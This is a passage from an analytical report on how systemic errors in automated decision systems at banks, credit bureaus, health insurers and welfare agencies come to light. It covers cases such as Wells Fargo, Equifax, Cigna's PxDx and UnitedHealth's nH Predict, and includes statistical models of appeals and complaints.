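Wells Fargo corrected the first error in October 2015 but said nothing publicly for another 34 months. Staff may have understood in 2015 that the tool had wrongly refused people, or they may have changed the fee calculation without asking how it had affected past applicants. The second explanation would fit the fact that the related error stayed in the tool for another two and a half years. According to the filing quoted in Gibbs Law Group's *Wells Fargo Revises Estimate*, an internal review identified the error. Gibbs represents customers in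 another case against the bank, but its quotation agrees with the press reports.

Wells Fargo initially set aside $8 million for the customers, about $12,800 each. It expected that it might have to pay more, according to American Banker's *Wells Fargo sets aside $8M to cover loan-mod mistakes*. A borrower whom the tool rejected in 2010 could have waited eight years to learn that she had qualified.

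### Three weeks of wrong credit scores

Equifax, an American credit bureau, collects records of people's borrowing and sells lenders credit scores, which estimate how likely a person is to repay. In March 2022 a mistake in a change to one of its servers caused wrong scores. Equifax's *Credit Score Coding Issue Fixed* dates the problem from 17 March to 6 April, when the company fixed it.

Estimates of the damage depend on what is counted. Equifax told the housing agency Freddie Mac that about 12% of the scores it released in those three weeks might have been wrong, according to KSL NewsRadio's *Equifax issued wrong credit scores for millions of consumers*. The Wall Street Journal's sources put the number of affected consumers in the millions. Equifax emphasised that fewer than 300,000 people had scores that moved by 25 points or more.

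A 25-point error matters most near a lender's cut-off. If a lender requires 660, an applicant whose true score is 670 is refused when it is reported as 645, and one whose true score is 640 gets the loan when it is reported as 665. Money's *Credit Score Snafu* reports that scores moved in either direction, so both kinds of mistake could have happened. The second applicant, like Dev, has no reason to complain.

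Errors in both directions are also harder to detect from a lender's totals. If about as many scores rose as fell, the average score and the share of approvals would hardly change, even though the lender was approving and refusing some of the wrong people. Comparing individuals' scores with their scores from a few weeks earlier would have worked better. A refused applicant would not necessarily have done better at another lender, because Equifax had sent wrong scores to several, reportedly including JPMorgan Chase, Wells Fargo and Ally, so lenders that seemed to decide independently could all make the same mistake.

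Equifax says only a small number of people may have received a different credit decision, based on what it called an "initial analysis" (Fortune, 2022). It knew how far each score had moved but not how each lender had used it, and it said it was still working with lenders to determine the effect. The low number is plausible because most scores aren't near a cut-off. But lenders can also charge a higher interest rate for a lower score, so a person could have lost money without being refused credit.

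It is unclear who first noticed the fault, but detection and correction together took no more than three weeks, the shortest time of any case in this section. According to Newser, a news summary site, Equifax began informing lenders in May, a trade publication reported the problem in June, and the Journal reported it on 2 August. Equifax issued its public statement that same day, almost four months after the fix. It advised people who thought the error had affected them to contact their lender, which assumed they could tell whether it had.

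### Finding an error and telling people about it

| Error | Ran | People affected | How it came to light | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commonwealth Bank: expenses left out | July 2011 to September 2015 | 10,729 | New manager's review | September 2016 |
| Wells Fargo: legal fees too high | March 2010 to April 2018 | About 870 | Internal review | August 2018 |
| Equifax: wrong scores | 17 March to 6 April 2022 | Under 300,000 by 25 points or more | Unclear | June 2022, in the trade press |

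At both banks in the table, staff found the error, as they found most of the breaches in ASIC's 2018 data. This is partly because outsiders had so little information. Dev never learns what rent the calculator used, and the Wells Fargo borrower never sees her fee. An employee can open the program and compare its inputs with the file, although at both banks years passed before one did. People who have worked with a system for a long time tend to take its results for granted, so it may also have mattered that the manager at Commonwealth Bank was new, though this is a guess from one case.

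None of the three companies told the public promptly, and each had someone else to tell first. Equifax first told lenders, who are its paying customers. Newser quotes its chief executive as telling investors in June that the effect would be "quite small" and "not something that's meaningful to Equifax". He may well have been right about the company's finances, but an applicant who lost a mortgage over 25 points would not consider the effect small, and she was not a paying customer.

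Wells Fargo disclosed the error in a filing for investors. The $8 million hardly matters to shareholders of a bank that size, and someone who lost a house in 2012 was unlikely to be reading its quarterly reports in 2018. National Mortgage News reports that the bank promised each affected customer a single contact person for help. Until then, these customers had depended on the bank to find out that they were owed anything.

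Commonwealth Bank did not report its error to ASIC until November 2015, about two months after becoming aware of it, and a gap in the law may have allowed the delay. Clive van Horen, an executive at the bank, told the Royal Commission that the bank had been advised that the error did not breach the Corporations Act, so the ten-day reporting deadline did not apply. The advice may have been correct, because ASIC issued its penalties under a different law, the National Credit Act, which requires lenders to check that a loan is suitable. Under the wider reporting rules in force since October 2021, a bank would probably have to report an error that led to thousands of unsuitable overdrafts.

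A duty to tell the regulator does not ensure that customers are told promptly. After Commonwealth Bank had agreed to repay $3 million to 2,700 business customers whom it had charged double interest, van Horen held back the letters to them for ten days, a short time compared with the years of overcharging. The New Daily's *CBA kept quiet on interest overcharging to dodge Parliamentary inquiry* (2018) reports that he admitted doing this to keep the matter from coming up at a parliamentary hearing on 7 March 2017.

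### Cigna's list of diagnoses

The banks and Equifax admitted their errors. Disputes over automated health insurance decisions are harder to judge because the insurers deny that their systems work as critics describe, and much of the evidence comes from former employees.

Cigna is one of the largest health insurers in the United States. In 2023 ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, and The Capitol Forum published an investigation of a Cigna system called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". Insurance laws in many states require a doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. Such a review can cost a few hundred dollars, about as much as many routine tests, so Cigna had found it cheaper to pay for those tests. According to the documents and former staff, PxDx removed most of the cost of saying no:

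1. Cigna lists the diagnoses for which it accepts a given test or procedure.
2. When a claim arrives, a program compares its diagnosis with the list.
3. If the diagnosis is missing from the list, the program marks the claim for denial.
4. One of Cigna's doctors signs a batch of these denials electronically without opening the patients' files.
5. The patient receives a letter with the doctor's signature, which calls the test "not medically necessary".

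A former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to process 50 claims. Cigna's internal records show more than 300,000 denials in two months of 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds each. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in the first two months of that year, which would have taken her about 40 hours at the average speed.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said the system exists to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that it was "incorrect" to describe doctors as rejecting claims without examining them. It also pointed out that these reviews happen after treatment, so they decide who pays and do not prevent care. The last point is fair, though a patient who gets an unexpected bill may skip the next test.

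Cigna's account of the system's purpose is harder to accept. In 2014 it considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list. According to a company presentation, Cigna was paying for this test "for all conditions without review", and adding it would lead Cigna to deny more than 17,800 additional claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or $135 a claim. Cigna also expected "a negative customer experience", but added the test anyway. If it was already paying every claim for the test without review, adding the test to the list could hardly have made payment much easier. Alan Muney, who designed PxDx, said that it let Cigna cheaply identify claims it had a right to deny, and that it had saved billions of dollars.

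The investigation establishes one clear case of a wrong denial. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, had a $350 blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna refused to pay. He appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, although the test is the way to document one. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer found it medically necessary, and Cigna paid.

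If the list rejected every first test for a deficiency on this reasoning, the error affected everyone with the same claim. One reversal is not enough to show that it did. Other entries on the list may be medically sound, and a careful doctor might have refused many of the same claims. As with the garnishee orders in New South Wales, the process could be unlawful even if many of its results were right. The Maryland Insurance Administration addressed only the process, saying that doctors who rubber-stamped the program's output would find it difficult to comply with state law.

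Two Cigna members make the same kind of allegation in a proposed class action in California. They accuse the company of failing to give claims the "thorough, fair, and objective" review that state rules require, according to The Hospitalist, a medical magazine. Cigna says it uses the technology to check coding. The complaint relies on the same average of 1.2 seconds, so it should not count as independent confirmation of ProPublica's findings.

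The idea of a detection lag also does not fit PxDx very well, because executives knew that doctors were not reading the files. Some executives thought the system might fall into a legal grey zone, but the legal department told them it was acceptable. Patients, however, could not see what had happened, because each letter carried a doctor's name.

### UnitedHealth's predicted discharge dates

UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer, faces a related accusation about a program named nH Predict. The program compares an older patient leaving hospital with records of earlier patients and estimates how many days of care, for example in a nursing home, the patient will need. In 2023 the medical news site STAT, citing internal documents and former employees, reported that managers had told staff to keep patients' stays within 1% of the predicted length. UnitedHealth replied that the program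 is a guide to the care a patient may need and does not make coverage decisions.

An average from earlier patients can be accurate and still be wrong for many individuals. Suppose half of the patients with a certain injury need 10 days of care and the other half need 24, so the prediction is 17 days. This does no harm if staff use it as a starting point and look at each patient's recovery. But if they treat it as a deadline, the patients who need 24 days lose a week of care. The central factual dispute is therefore about how employees used the prediction.

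Families of patients sued in Minnesota in November 2023. In February 2025 a federal judge allowed their breach of contract claims to continue and dismissed most of the others, without deciding whether the program had wrongly denied care. The complaint's most widely repeated allegation is that nH Predict has a 90% error rate, which the plaintiffs base on the share of appealed denials that are reversed.

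### What a reversal rate can show

In a letter to Cigna that ProPublica reported, Cathy McMorris Rodgers, the chair of a US House of Representatives committee, noted that members of the company's Medicare Advantage plans (private plans mainly for people over 65) appeal about one in five refusals to authorise a procedure in advance. About 80% of these appeals succeed. This success rate describes only the people who appealed, and they may be quite unlike those who did not.

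Out of 1,000 denials, then, 200 people appeal and 160 win. Assume for the moment that every appeal reaches the right answer. These numbers are still compatible with very different error rates:

| Wrong denials out of 1,000 | Wrongly denied people who appeal | Rightly denied people who appeal |
|---|---|---|
| 200 (20%) | 160 of 200 (80%) | 40 of 800 (5%) |
| 800 (80%) | 160 of 800 (20%) | 40 of 200 (20%) |
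| 900 (90%) | 160 of 900 (18%) | 40 of 100 (40%) |

Each row has 200 appeals and 160 reversals. The reversal rate equals the error rate only in the second row, where wrongly and rightly denied people are equally likely to appeal.

The error rate could fall in an even wider range than the table suggests. If none of the 800 people who accepted the denial had a good case, only the 160 reversed denials were wrong, an error rate of 16%. If all 800 did, 960 denials were wrong, an error rate of 96%. In general, when a share *a* of people appeal and a share *r* of those appeals succeed, the error rate is between *ar* and *ar* + (1 − *a*).

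When fewer people appeal, the reversal rate is less useful for estimating how many denials were wrong. Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal a PxDx denial. If 80% of those appeals succeeded, the error rate across all denials could be anything from 4% to 99%. PBS News Hour cites federal data in which customers appealed only about 0.2% of denials. At that rate, even if 90% of appeals succeeded, almost any error rate would be possible.

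It is impossible to tell from appeals alone whether the error rate among all denials is higher or lower than the reversal rate. People with strong cases probably appeal more often, since a doctor who is sure that a treatment was necessary will help with the paperwork, while a patient who knows that the plan excludes it may not bother. In that case the error rate is lower than the reversal rate, and 90% would be too high for nH Predict. But the bias can also go the other way. Someone recovering from a stroke may have an excellent case but lack the strength to pursue it, and a healthier person with a weak case may have the time. The size of the bill and having a relative who understands insurance also affect who appeals.

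A reversal on appeal does not always mean that the original decision was unreasonable. A hospital may send records that were missing the first time, or the insurer may pay because arguing costs more than the claim. A failed appeal does not prove that the denial was correct either. Van Terheyden lost his first appeal over a blood test and won his second.

McMorris Rodgers made her point conditional on these figures being illustrative of Cigna's other business. They cover requests for approval before treatment, whereas PxDx is used to deny payment for tests that patients have already had, so they don't show that 80% of PxDx denials were wrong. Still, a reversal rate of 80% is a good reason to examine the denials that nobody appealed, because at least 16% of all the denials were overturned on review.

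That examination need not be large. If an insurer chose 400 denials at random and had independent doctors read the full files, the share they found wrong would usually be within five percentage points of the true rate, apart from the doctors' own mistakes. Michigan reviewed all its unappealed fraud penalties, so its figure of 70% describes those decisions as a whole. The 80% at Cigna and the 90% in the lawsuit against UnitedHealth don't describe the insurers' denials as a whole.

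## Who notices, who proves and who forces a stop

ProPublica's reporters showed that Cigna's doctors signed denials in batches without opening the patients' files, but they established only one clearly wrong denial. They exposed a process without proving that it contained a systemic error. The word "discovery" blurs this difference, so it helps to split it into four roles:

1. noticing that a decision, or the method behind it, is wrong
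2. proving that the error is systemic, by showing that many decisions are wrong for the same reason
3. making the error public
4. forcing the organisation to stop, unless it stops of its own accord

In the British State Pension case, some pensioners noticed that they were getting too little. Steve Webb and the journalist Tanya Jefferies made the problem public, but the figure they published had to be an estimate because only DWP held everyone's records. DWP then proved the error by scanning its whole system. It also made the corrections, though it's hard to say how much it would have corrected without Webb and Jefferies.

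In this case, the publicity came before the proof. Nobody knows when people first noticed something wrong, because a woman who thought her payment was too low in 1990 but didn't pursue it would have left no record.

### Thirteen errors side by side

The tables below cover the errors from the earlier sections. They leave out the Cigna and UnitedHealth systems because the insurers deny that there was an error. A question mark means the evidence for an entry is weak or the entry depends on a judgement.

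| Error | Onset | First signal | Public exposure | Stop | Detection lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue NSW, orders without a lawful decision | Jan 2016 | Unknown | By 2021 (?) | March 2019 | Unknown |
| Australian job-seeker cancellations | April 2022 | April 2021, a query about the draft bill (?) | Nov 2024 | July 2024 | 17 months |
| Robodebt | July 2015 | Nov 2014, legal advice | By end of 2016 | Nov 2019 | None, or 44 months (?) |
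| Michigan fraud findings | Oct 2013 | Unknown | By April 2016 | Aug 2015 | Unknown |
| Dutch all-or-nothing recovery | By 2009 | 2009, legal advice | Aug 2017 (?) | Late 2019 | Little or none (?) |
| UK pensions | 1985 | Unknown | 2020 | From 2021 (?) | 35 years |
| UK child benefit | Aug 2025 | 2024, pilot results (?) | Oct 2025 (?) | End of Oct 2025 | About 10 weeks |
| Medicaid renewals | 2023 (?) | Unknown | Sept 2023 (?) | From Sept 2023 (?) | Under 8 months (?) |
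| Swedish job-seeker sanctions | Unknown | By 2018, missing letters | 2019 | Autumn 2018 | Unknown |
| Commonwealth Bank, overdraft approvals | July 2011 | Unknown | Sept 2016 | Sept 2015 | 50 months |
| Commonwealth Bank, double interest | By 2013 | 2013, a customer's complaint | 2017 or 2018 (?) | March 2018 | Unknown |
| Wells Fargo, mortgage modifications | March 2010 | Unknown | Aug 2018 | April 2018 | Up to 67 months for the first error (?) |
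| Equifax scores | March 2022 | Unknown | June 2022 | April 2022 | Under 3 weeks |

The second table gives the people or bodies that filled each role.

| Error | Noticed | Proved systemic | Made public | Forced or decided the stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue NSW | NSW Ombudsman (?) | NSW Ombudsman | NSW Ombudsman (?) | Revenue NSW (?) |
| Job-seeker cancellations | Outside lawyers | Lawyers, in draft advice (?) | DEWR | DEWR |
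| Robodebt | Legal advisers to the social services department | Federal Court (?) | Claimants and their supporters (?) | Government, shortly before a court order |
| Michigan | Unknown | The agency, in its 2017 review | FOX 17 and others (?) | Unknown |
| Dutch recovery | The state's lawyer (?) | National Ombudsman, for one group of families (?) | National Ombudsman (?) | Ministers and the Council of State |
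| UK pensions | Pensioners | DWP | Webb and Jefferies | DWP, under pressure |
| UK child benefit | Parents | HMRC | Parents, MPs and journalists | HMRC, under pressure |
| Medicaid | Unknown | The states, when CMS asked | CMS | CMS |
| Swedish sanctions | Staff | Staff | SVT | The agency |
| Overdraft approvals | A new manager | Bank staff | ASIC and the bank | The bank |
| Double interest | A customer | Bank staff | Unknown | Unknown |
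| Wells Fargo | Staff (?) | Staff | Wells Fargo | Wells Fargo |
| Equifax | Unknown | Equifax (?) | Trade press | Equifax |

In the ten cases where the first person or group to notice the error is known or probable, it was victims in three, lawyers in three, staff in three and an ombudsman in one. Journalists were not the first to notice in any of the ten, but they were the first to publicise an error, or among the first, in at least five cases. In nine of the 13 cases the organisation's own staff proved that the error was systemic, usually because nobody else could search all the files.

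Thirteen cases are too few to support percentages. All of them eventually became public, so the tables probably overstate the role of the people who publicised them. The split between noticing and proving seems less likely to result from how the cases were selected, because a person can notice an error from one letter, but proving that it is systemic normally takes many files.

Errors of law are an exception. An unlawful rule is unlawful in every file, so a lawyer with an accurate description of the process can find the error without reading any cases. All three errors that lawyers noticed first were errors of law, and they noticed the Robodebt error eight months before the first wrong decision. No lawyer could have found Commonwealth Bank's error this way. Its calculator used $0 for rent, but any description of it would have listed the applicant's rent as an input.

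### What each of them needed

An adviser's opinion goes to whoever asked for it. The advice against income averaging stayed in one department while another built the scheme, and the Dutch tax administration read its lawyer's advice and chose the stricter option. Lawyers who sue don't depend on the agency's goodwill, but they need a client with standing to sue, meaning someone the decision has harmed, and silent errors produce few such clients.

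Reporters can start with the victims when the victims know that something is wrong, as FOX 17 did in Michigan. When victims can't see the problem, reporters need internal documents or data, such as the Cigna records that ProPublica obtained.

*Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination* (2023), by the non-profit newsroom Lighthouse Reports, describes how hard it is to get code and models from governments. The newsroom was investigating models that select benefit claimants for fraud checks. These models don't decide claims, and whether their unequal results count as errors depends partly on how one defines fairness, but a reporter investigating automated adjudication would face similar obstacles. Over two years, the newsroom sent more than 100 information requests in a dozen countries. Of the dozens of cities it contacted, only Rotterdam was willing to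 share its code, and it handed over the model itself only when it faced a possible court case. The reporters could then run the model, change its 315 inputs and see who received a high score. They found that it discriminated by ethnicity, age, gender and parenthood, and experts told them it did little better than picking people at random.

In Sweden, reporters had to get information without the agency's cooperation. Lighthouse Reports' *How we tested outcome data against six different statistical fairness definitions* concerns the Social Insurance Agency, which pays parents who stay home with sick children and is separate from the employment service in the tables. The agency refused the reporters' requests for three years. When they asked for figures they knew it had published in its annual reports, it told them the figures were confidential.

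The ISF, a supervisory body, had already examined the agency's model in 2018 and concluded that it did not treat people equally. The agency rejected that conclusion. The reporters later found the ISF's report and asked for the underlying data, and the ISF released the dataset that the agency had refused to give them. They used this evidence to put pressure on the agency, years after the ISF had noticed the problem.

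The dataset covered 6,129 people whom the agency had investigated in 2017, of whom 5,082 were selected by the model and 1,047 at random. If investigators check only the people a model selects, and the model mostly selects women, they will find most of the mistakes among women even if men make just as many. The random sample let the reporters compare men and women independently of the model's choices. Women in that sample made no more mistakes than men, but the model was more than 1.5 times as likely to select them. The agency did not dispute this analysis, but answered that being selected was no disadvantage because a human investigator always made the final decision.

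Ombudsmen can ask an agency for records that it would refuse a reporter, but they have to know what to ask for. The NSW Ombudsman did not know at first that Revenue NSW had automated its orders. A critical report also does not always end a practice. The Dutch National Ombudsman published his findings in August 2017, but the all-or-nothing approach lasted until late 2019.

Outside auditors also had access to the records, but in every case where it is known who noticed the error first, it was someone else. The National Audit Office examined the pension and child benefit errors after others had exposed them, and Michigan's Auditor General reported eight months after the automated fraud findings had stopped. The auditors did help explain the errors, and much of what is known about why DWP's prompts failed and why HMRC moved its payroll check comes from them. They might have found some of the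 errors earlier if they had been sent in earlier, though the pension errors were rare enough that a modest sample could have missed them.

Insiders had the easiest access, but in several cases they had no one who would act on their warnings. Commonwealth Bank did act, fixing its overdraft calculator within weeks of the new manager's finding. Palmen, the Dutch legal specialist, understood her case at least as well, but the managers who received her memo kept it within the division.

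### Why governments gave up 61 systems

Redden and colleagues collected a much larger set of cases, 61 in total, for their study of paused and cancelled public systems. Between February and September 2020, they asked researchers and civil society groups for examples from Australia, New Zealand, Europe and North America, and searched news reports, government documents and websites. They wrote a short account of each system and counted the factors that contributed to each decision to pause or cancel. For 12 of the systems, they also read court documents, audits and research, and interviewed 23 people in all.

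Internal government or political doubts about effectiveness contributed to 31 of the decisions, criticism or protest by civil society groups to 26, critical media investigations to 24, legal action to 19 and critical reviews by government bodies to 12. These factors often overlap. The counts for all ten of the study's categories add up to 147, or about 2.4 per system, and almost every case with a critical government review also had critical media coverage.

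Only 12 of the 61 systems concerned welfare and benefits fraud. More than half were in policing and law, and many of those involved facial recognition. Eighteen of the 61 were subject to bans or moratoriums that apparently came before any use, so there were no wrong decisions to discover. The 19 instances of "legal action" include nine in which city councils passed ordinances against facial recognition or predictive policing, which leaves about ten lawsuits, formal complaints and similar actions.

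The most relevant group is the 31 systems that governments stopped after putting them into use (a separate count from the 31 with doubts about effectiveness). Media coverage played a part in 17 of these decisions, and a government review or legal challenge in 18. At least four systems had both, and as many as 13 could have had neither. The media probably played a part in a smaller share of all such decisions, because the researchers relied partly on news reports to find their cases and could easily have missed bad programs that agencies switched off quietly.

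These are reasons for cancelling a system. When an agency cancels a program because it doesn't work, somebody must have noticed the failure, perhaps years before, but the count does not show who. Redden and colleagues credit legal challenges with eventually stopping the Australian and Michigan systems, although they point out that both had continued for years while reviews, press coverage and advocates made the damage plain. Of the four roles, the study mostly covers forcing a stop. It also offers some evidence on publicity, since in many cases the press revealed that a system existed.

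### Who exposes fraud

Research on fraud deals more directly with who finds a problem first. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They started from shareholder lawsuits, filtered out the frivolous ones and read roughly 800 news articles per case to identify who started each exposure. Often this was someone other than the person the media called the whistleblower. For Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, they credit the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal* rather than the well-known insider Sherron Watkins.

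They then set aside the frauds that companies had revealed through their own governance. Among the remaining 152, no single group dominated:

| Who brought the fraud to light | Share |
|---|---|
| Employees | 17% |
| Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls | 14.5% |
| Media | 13% |
| Industry regulators | 13% |
| Auditors | 10.5% |
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the markets regulator | 7% |

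The auditors and the SEC, who had a legal duty to look, together found fewer than one fraud in five. Dyck and colleagues put this down partly to the fact that employees come across evidence in their ordinary work, while outsiders have to search for it. When the researchers weighted each fraud by the fines and settlements that followed, the media's share rose to almost a quarter, perhaps because a big scandal does more for a reporter's career. They also admit that an employee may have secretly tipped off some of the other sources, in which case the 17% credited to employees is too low.

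Incentives mattered too. An American employee who reveals a fraud against the government can receive 15% to 30% of the money recovered. Such frauds are common in health care, where employees exposed 41% of the cases, compared with 14% in other industries. Without a reward, an employee's prospects are poor. Of the employees who gave their names, 82% said they had been fired, had quit under duress or had seen their jobs change significantly.

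*Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), is more recent and covers smaller crimes, mostly theft by staff. It uses 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories, reported by ACFE members who had investigated them between January 2024 and September 2025. Tips uncovered 43% of these frauds, nearly three times as many as internal audit, the next most common method. Employees supplied 55% of the tips and customers 21%. Customers' tips therefore account for about 9% of all cases, the same share that ASIC found for customer complaints in its breach data.

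The median fraud had lasted 12 months when it was detected, compared with about 30 months for ASIC's breaches. The median was six months for frauds detected through surveillance, seven for those found by automated transaction monitoring, 12 for those found through tips, and 24 for those the organisation first heard about from the police. ACFE concludes that active methods can detect fraud up to four times faster than passive ones. This likely overstates the advantage of active methods. If internal checks catch the simple frauds early, the police are left with better-hidden ones, which would have lasted longer anyway.

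Fraud lasted a median of 11 months in organisations with a formal way of reporting it, such as a hotline or web form, and 17 months in those without one. The reporting system may not explain the whole difference, since an organisation that sets one up probably takes other precautions too.

### Why an error is not like a fraud

The perpetrator of a fraud knows about it from the first day, and colleagues may know or suspect. ACFE found that 84% of fraudsters had displayed at least one behavioural warning sign. Refusing to take holidays is one that investigators look for. When the cause is a line of code that halves monthly pay, there is no such behaviour to notice. A systemic error may run for months or years before anyone knows about it, and until then no hotline or reward can produce a tip.

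On the other hand, nobody is hiding an honest mistake. In ACFE's cases, only 11% of the frauds involved no concealment, and in 39% somebody had created false paper documents. An auditor at Commonwealth Bank would have found genuine application forms that listed the rent, and a calculator showing $0.

Tips should therefore uncover a smaller share of errors than of frauds, and inspections a larger share. ASIC's data fit this loosely. Internal audit and compliance departments found 23% of the breaches in ASIC's data, while internal audit found 15% of the frauds in ACFE's survey, and whistleblowers revealed only one breach in 715. But the categories don't match well, because a bank employee who mentions a problem to her manager would probably count as staff in ASIC's figures and as a tip in ACFE's.

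Some cases are hard to classify as either fraud or error. Dyck and colleagues can't say which of their alleged frauds were deliberate, because the lawsuits ended in settlements, and they concede that some may have been gross negligence or mistakes. Robodebt could have begun as a misreading of the law, but officials later colluded to hide its legal defect. That concealment made the defect hard to find by inspection, as it does with fraud, but it also meant that insiders knew and could have tipped someone off.

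### Patrols and alarms

In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, a study of how the US Congress oversees government agencies, McCubbins and Schwartz (1984) gave political scientists terms for the two main ways of finding trouble. In "police patrol" oversight, according to a lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare, Congress looks for problems directly, by reading documents, commissioning studies, making field observations and holding hearings. This is expensive. In "fire alarm" oversight, Congress sets up a system for citizens and interest groups to do the monitoring. They then bear most of the cost of searching, and Congress can wait until somebody reports a problem.

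Random inspection is more likely to find an error that affects a larger share of files, while complaints depend on victims noticing the error. Suppose an office holds 2 million files, and a mistake affects one in 1,000 of them, or 2,000 people. An inspector who reads 500 files at random has a chance of 1 − 0.999^500, or about 39%, of seeing at least one affected file. Reading 3,000 files would raise this to 95%. If the error is visible to victims and one in 50 complains, the office receives 40 complaints without searching. If victims can't see the error, the office receives no complaints, but the inspector's chances stay the same.

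Complaints started the process in the pension and child benefit cases. Internal checks, such as the manager's review at Commonwealth Bank and the internal review at Wells Fargo, brought other errors to light. Outside lawyers, however, spotted the unlawful job-seeker cancellations while advising DEWR on another matter. Many of the breaches ASIC examined also surfaced while staff were updating a process for some other reason. Perhaps people often detect errors in the course of ordinary work, as Dyck and colleagues found with fraud.

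An alarm can also prompt a patrol, as the examples from Webb and Jefferies did at DWP. The combination makes sense because a complaint is good evidence that one decision is wrong but poor evidence about the others. Redden and colleagues describe a similar case in Canada, where press reports about Clearview AI, a company that sells facial recognition to the police, led privacy commissioners to open a joint investigation. The company then said it would stop offering the service there.

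Reviews that begin without a complaint or other warning are rarer in the study by Redden and colleagues. In one case, the German state of Baden-Württemberg invited outside researchers to evaluate a predictive policing program during a trial, and their review informed the state's decision not to adopt the program. The study also cites a proposal by the legal scholar Michael Veale and others to give information and privacy commissioners enough resources to investigate algorithms before anyone complains.

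More inspection would help only if the inspectors compared decisions with something other than the program's own rules. Revenue NSW ran its traffic-light check every night, but the check did not compare decisions with anything outside those rules.

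## Why complaints and appeals do not add up to an alarm

Fire-alarm oversight works only if complaints about the same error reach somebody who can see what they have in common. For Mara's missing $25 a fortnight, that would take five steps. She must notice that the payment is wrong, blame the agency for it and complain. Then an official must believe her, and somebody must record her complaint as a sign of a fault that may affect other people. Most cases stop at one of these steps, so an agency can answer hundreds of complaints about one error without ever recording that they are connected.

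### Naming, blaming and claiming

*The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes* (Felstiner, Abel and Sarat, 1981) calls the first three steps of a dispute "naming, blaming, claiming". A person names an injury when she recognises that something has harmed her. Shipyard workers who installed asbestos insulation used to take it for granted that they would have trouble breathing after ten years. Asbestosis became an acknowledged disease and a ground for compensation only when they began to see their trouble breathing as a problem. Blaming means holding somebody else responsible and believing something could be done about the injury. Claiming means telling whoever is responsible and asking for a remedy.

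Felstiner and colleagues argue that most potential disputes end early because people don't notice the harm, don't think anyone is at fault, or grumble to friends but not to the organisation. They suggest that noticing the harm, which they call "naming", may be the most important step. Their article offers a framework rather than measurements. Disputes that end at the naming step are especially hard to count, because a researcher who asks pensioners whether their payments are too low may prompt them to check.

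People who blame themselves for a bad experience are less likely to see it as an injury, and less likely to speak up even if they do. The mother whose son lost Medicaid cover after she did not return a form would probably blame herself and not complain.

Governments often try to make claiming easier, for example by waiving court costs or creating small claims courts. Felstiner and colleagues suspect that these measures mainly help people who already know they have a grievance. A free appeal doesn't help Mara while her letter looks normal to her.

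### A model with invented numbers

Suppose an organisation makes *N* wrong decisions a month, and victims recognise a share *r* of them as wrong. Victims blame the organisation for a share *c* of those and complain, and staff believe a share *k* of the complaints and record them as signs of a systemic error. If these steps are independent, staff make an average of *N* × *r* × *c* × *k* such records, or flags, a month.

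Suppose *N* = 1,000, *r* = 0.2, *c* = 0.05 and *k* = 0.02, all invented numbers. Each month, 1,000 people receive a wrong decision, 200 of them notice and 10 complain. Staff flag 2% of complaints, or one every five months on average. If managers want ten flags before they pay for an investigation, they wait 50 months on average. By then the program has made 50,000 wrong decisions and the agency has received 500 complaints.

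Luck matters too. If flags arrive at random, the chance of getting none in the first year is e^(−0.2 × 12), or about 9%.

| What changes | Complaints a month | Flags a month | Average wait for the first flag | Average wait for ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 0.2 | 5 months | 50 months |
| *N* falls to 100 | 1 | 0.02 | 50 months | 500 months |
| *r* falls to 0.01, as for a silent error | 0.5 | 0.01 | 100 months | 1,000 months |
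| *c* rises to 0.1 | 20 | 0.4 | 2.5 months | 25 months |
| *k* rises to 0.5 | 10 | 5 | 6 days | 2 months |

The average number of wrong decisions before the first flag is 1/(*r* × *c* × *k*), which is 5,000 in the original example and does not depend on *N*. An error that affects ten times as many people a month is flagged ten times sooner on average, but by then it has affected the same number of people.

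Doubling any one of the three probabilities has the same effect on the flags, but some can rise further than others. Even if every victim noticed, *r* would rise only fivefold, while *k* could rise fiftyfold. *k* is also the only one that depends entirely on the organisation's own staff.

The assumption of independence fails in several ways. One victim's story can alert others. Felstiner and colleagues describe a woman who talked on a Chicago television programme about winning damages from the police for strip-searching her during a routine traffic stop. Hundreds of women then telephoned the station with similar stories. After publicity like this, *r* and *c* jump for everyone at once, so the model underestimates complaints about errors that have already reached the news.

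People who are more likely to notice an error may also be more likely to complain about it. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 victims are confident with paperwork, and 60% of them notice the error and 20% of those who notice complain. Among the other 800, 10% notice and 1.25% of those complain. Averaged over all 1,000 people, *r* and *c* are still 0.2 and 0.05, but the agency now receives 25 complaints a month instead of 10, 24 of them from the confident group. An error that affected only the other 800 would produce one complaint a month.

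Independence matters most for *k*, because the same staff handle all the complaints with the same forms. Suppose that half of all agencies flag 4% of complaints and the other half flag none, perhaps because their software has no field for a flag. The average is still 2%, but the first half get their first flag after two and a half months on average, while the second half never get one, however many people complain.

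### How few people appeal

*Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026), by the health policy organisation KFF, analyses federal data on plans sold through HealthCare.gov, where Americans without an employer's plan can buy insurance. Insurers denied about 85 million claims from providers in their networks in 2024. Patients appealed at least 262,982 of these denials, or 0.3%, and insurers upheld about two-thirds of the decisions appealed. At least 5,881 appeals went on to an independent reviewer, or roughly one for every 14,000 denials.

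The 0.3% cannot replace *c* in the model, because nobody knows how many of the denials were wrong. A quarter of the reasons insurers gave were administrative, such as a duplicate claim or missing information, and patients have no reason to appeal when a duplicate is denied. In a 2023 KFF survey, only one in ten insured adults who had a problem with their insurance in the past year had filed a formal appeal. This is still about 30 times the rate per denied claim, although a "problem" need not be a denial and one patient can have many denied claims.

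Some of them may not have known they could. In the same survey, only 40% of consumers, and 34% of those with marketplace plans, believed they had a legal right to take a dispute to a government agency or an independent medical expert.

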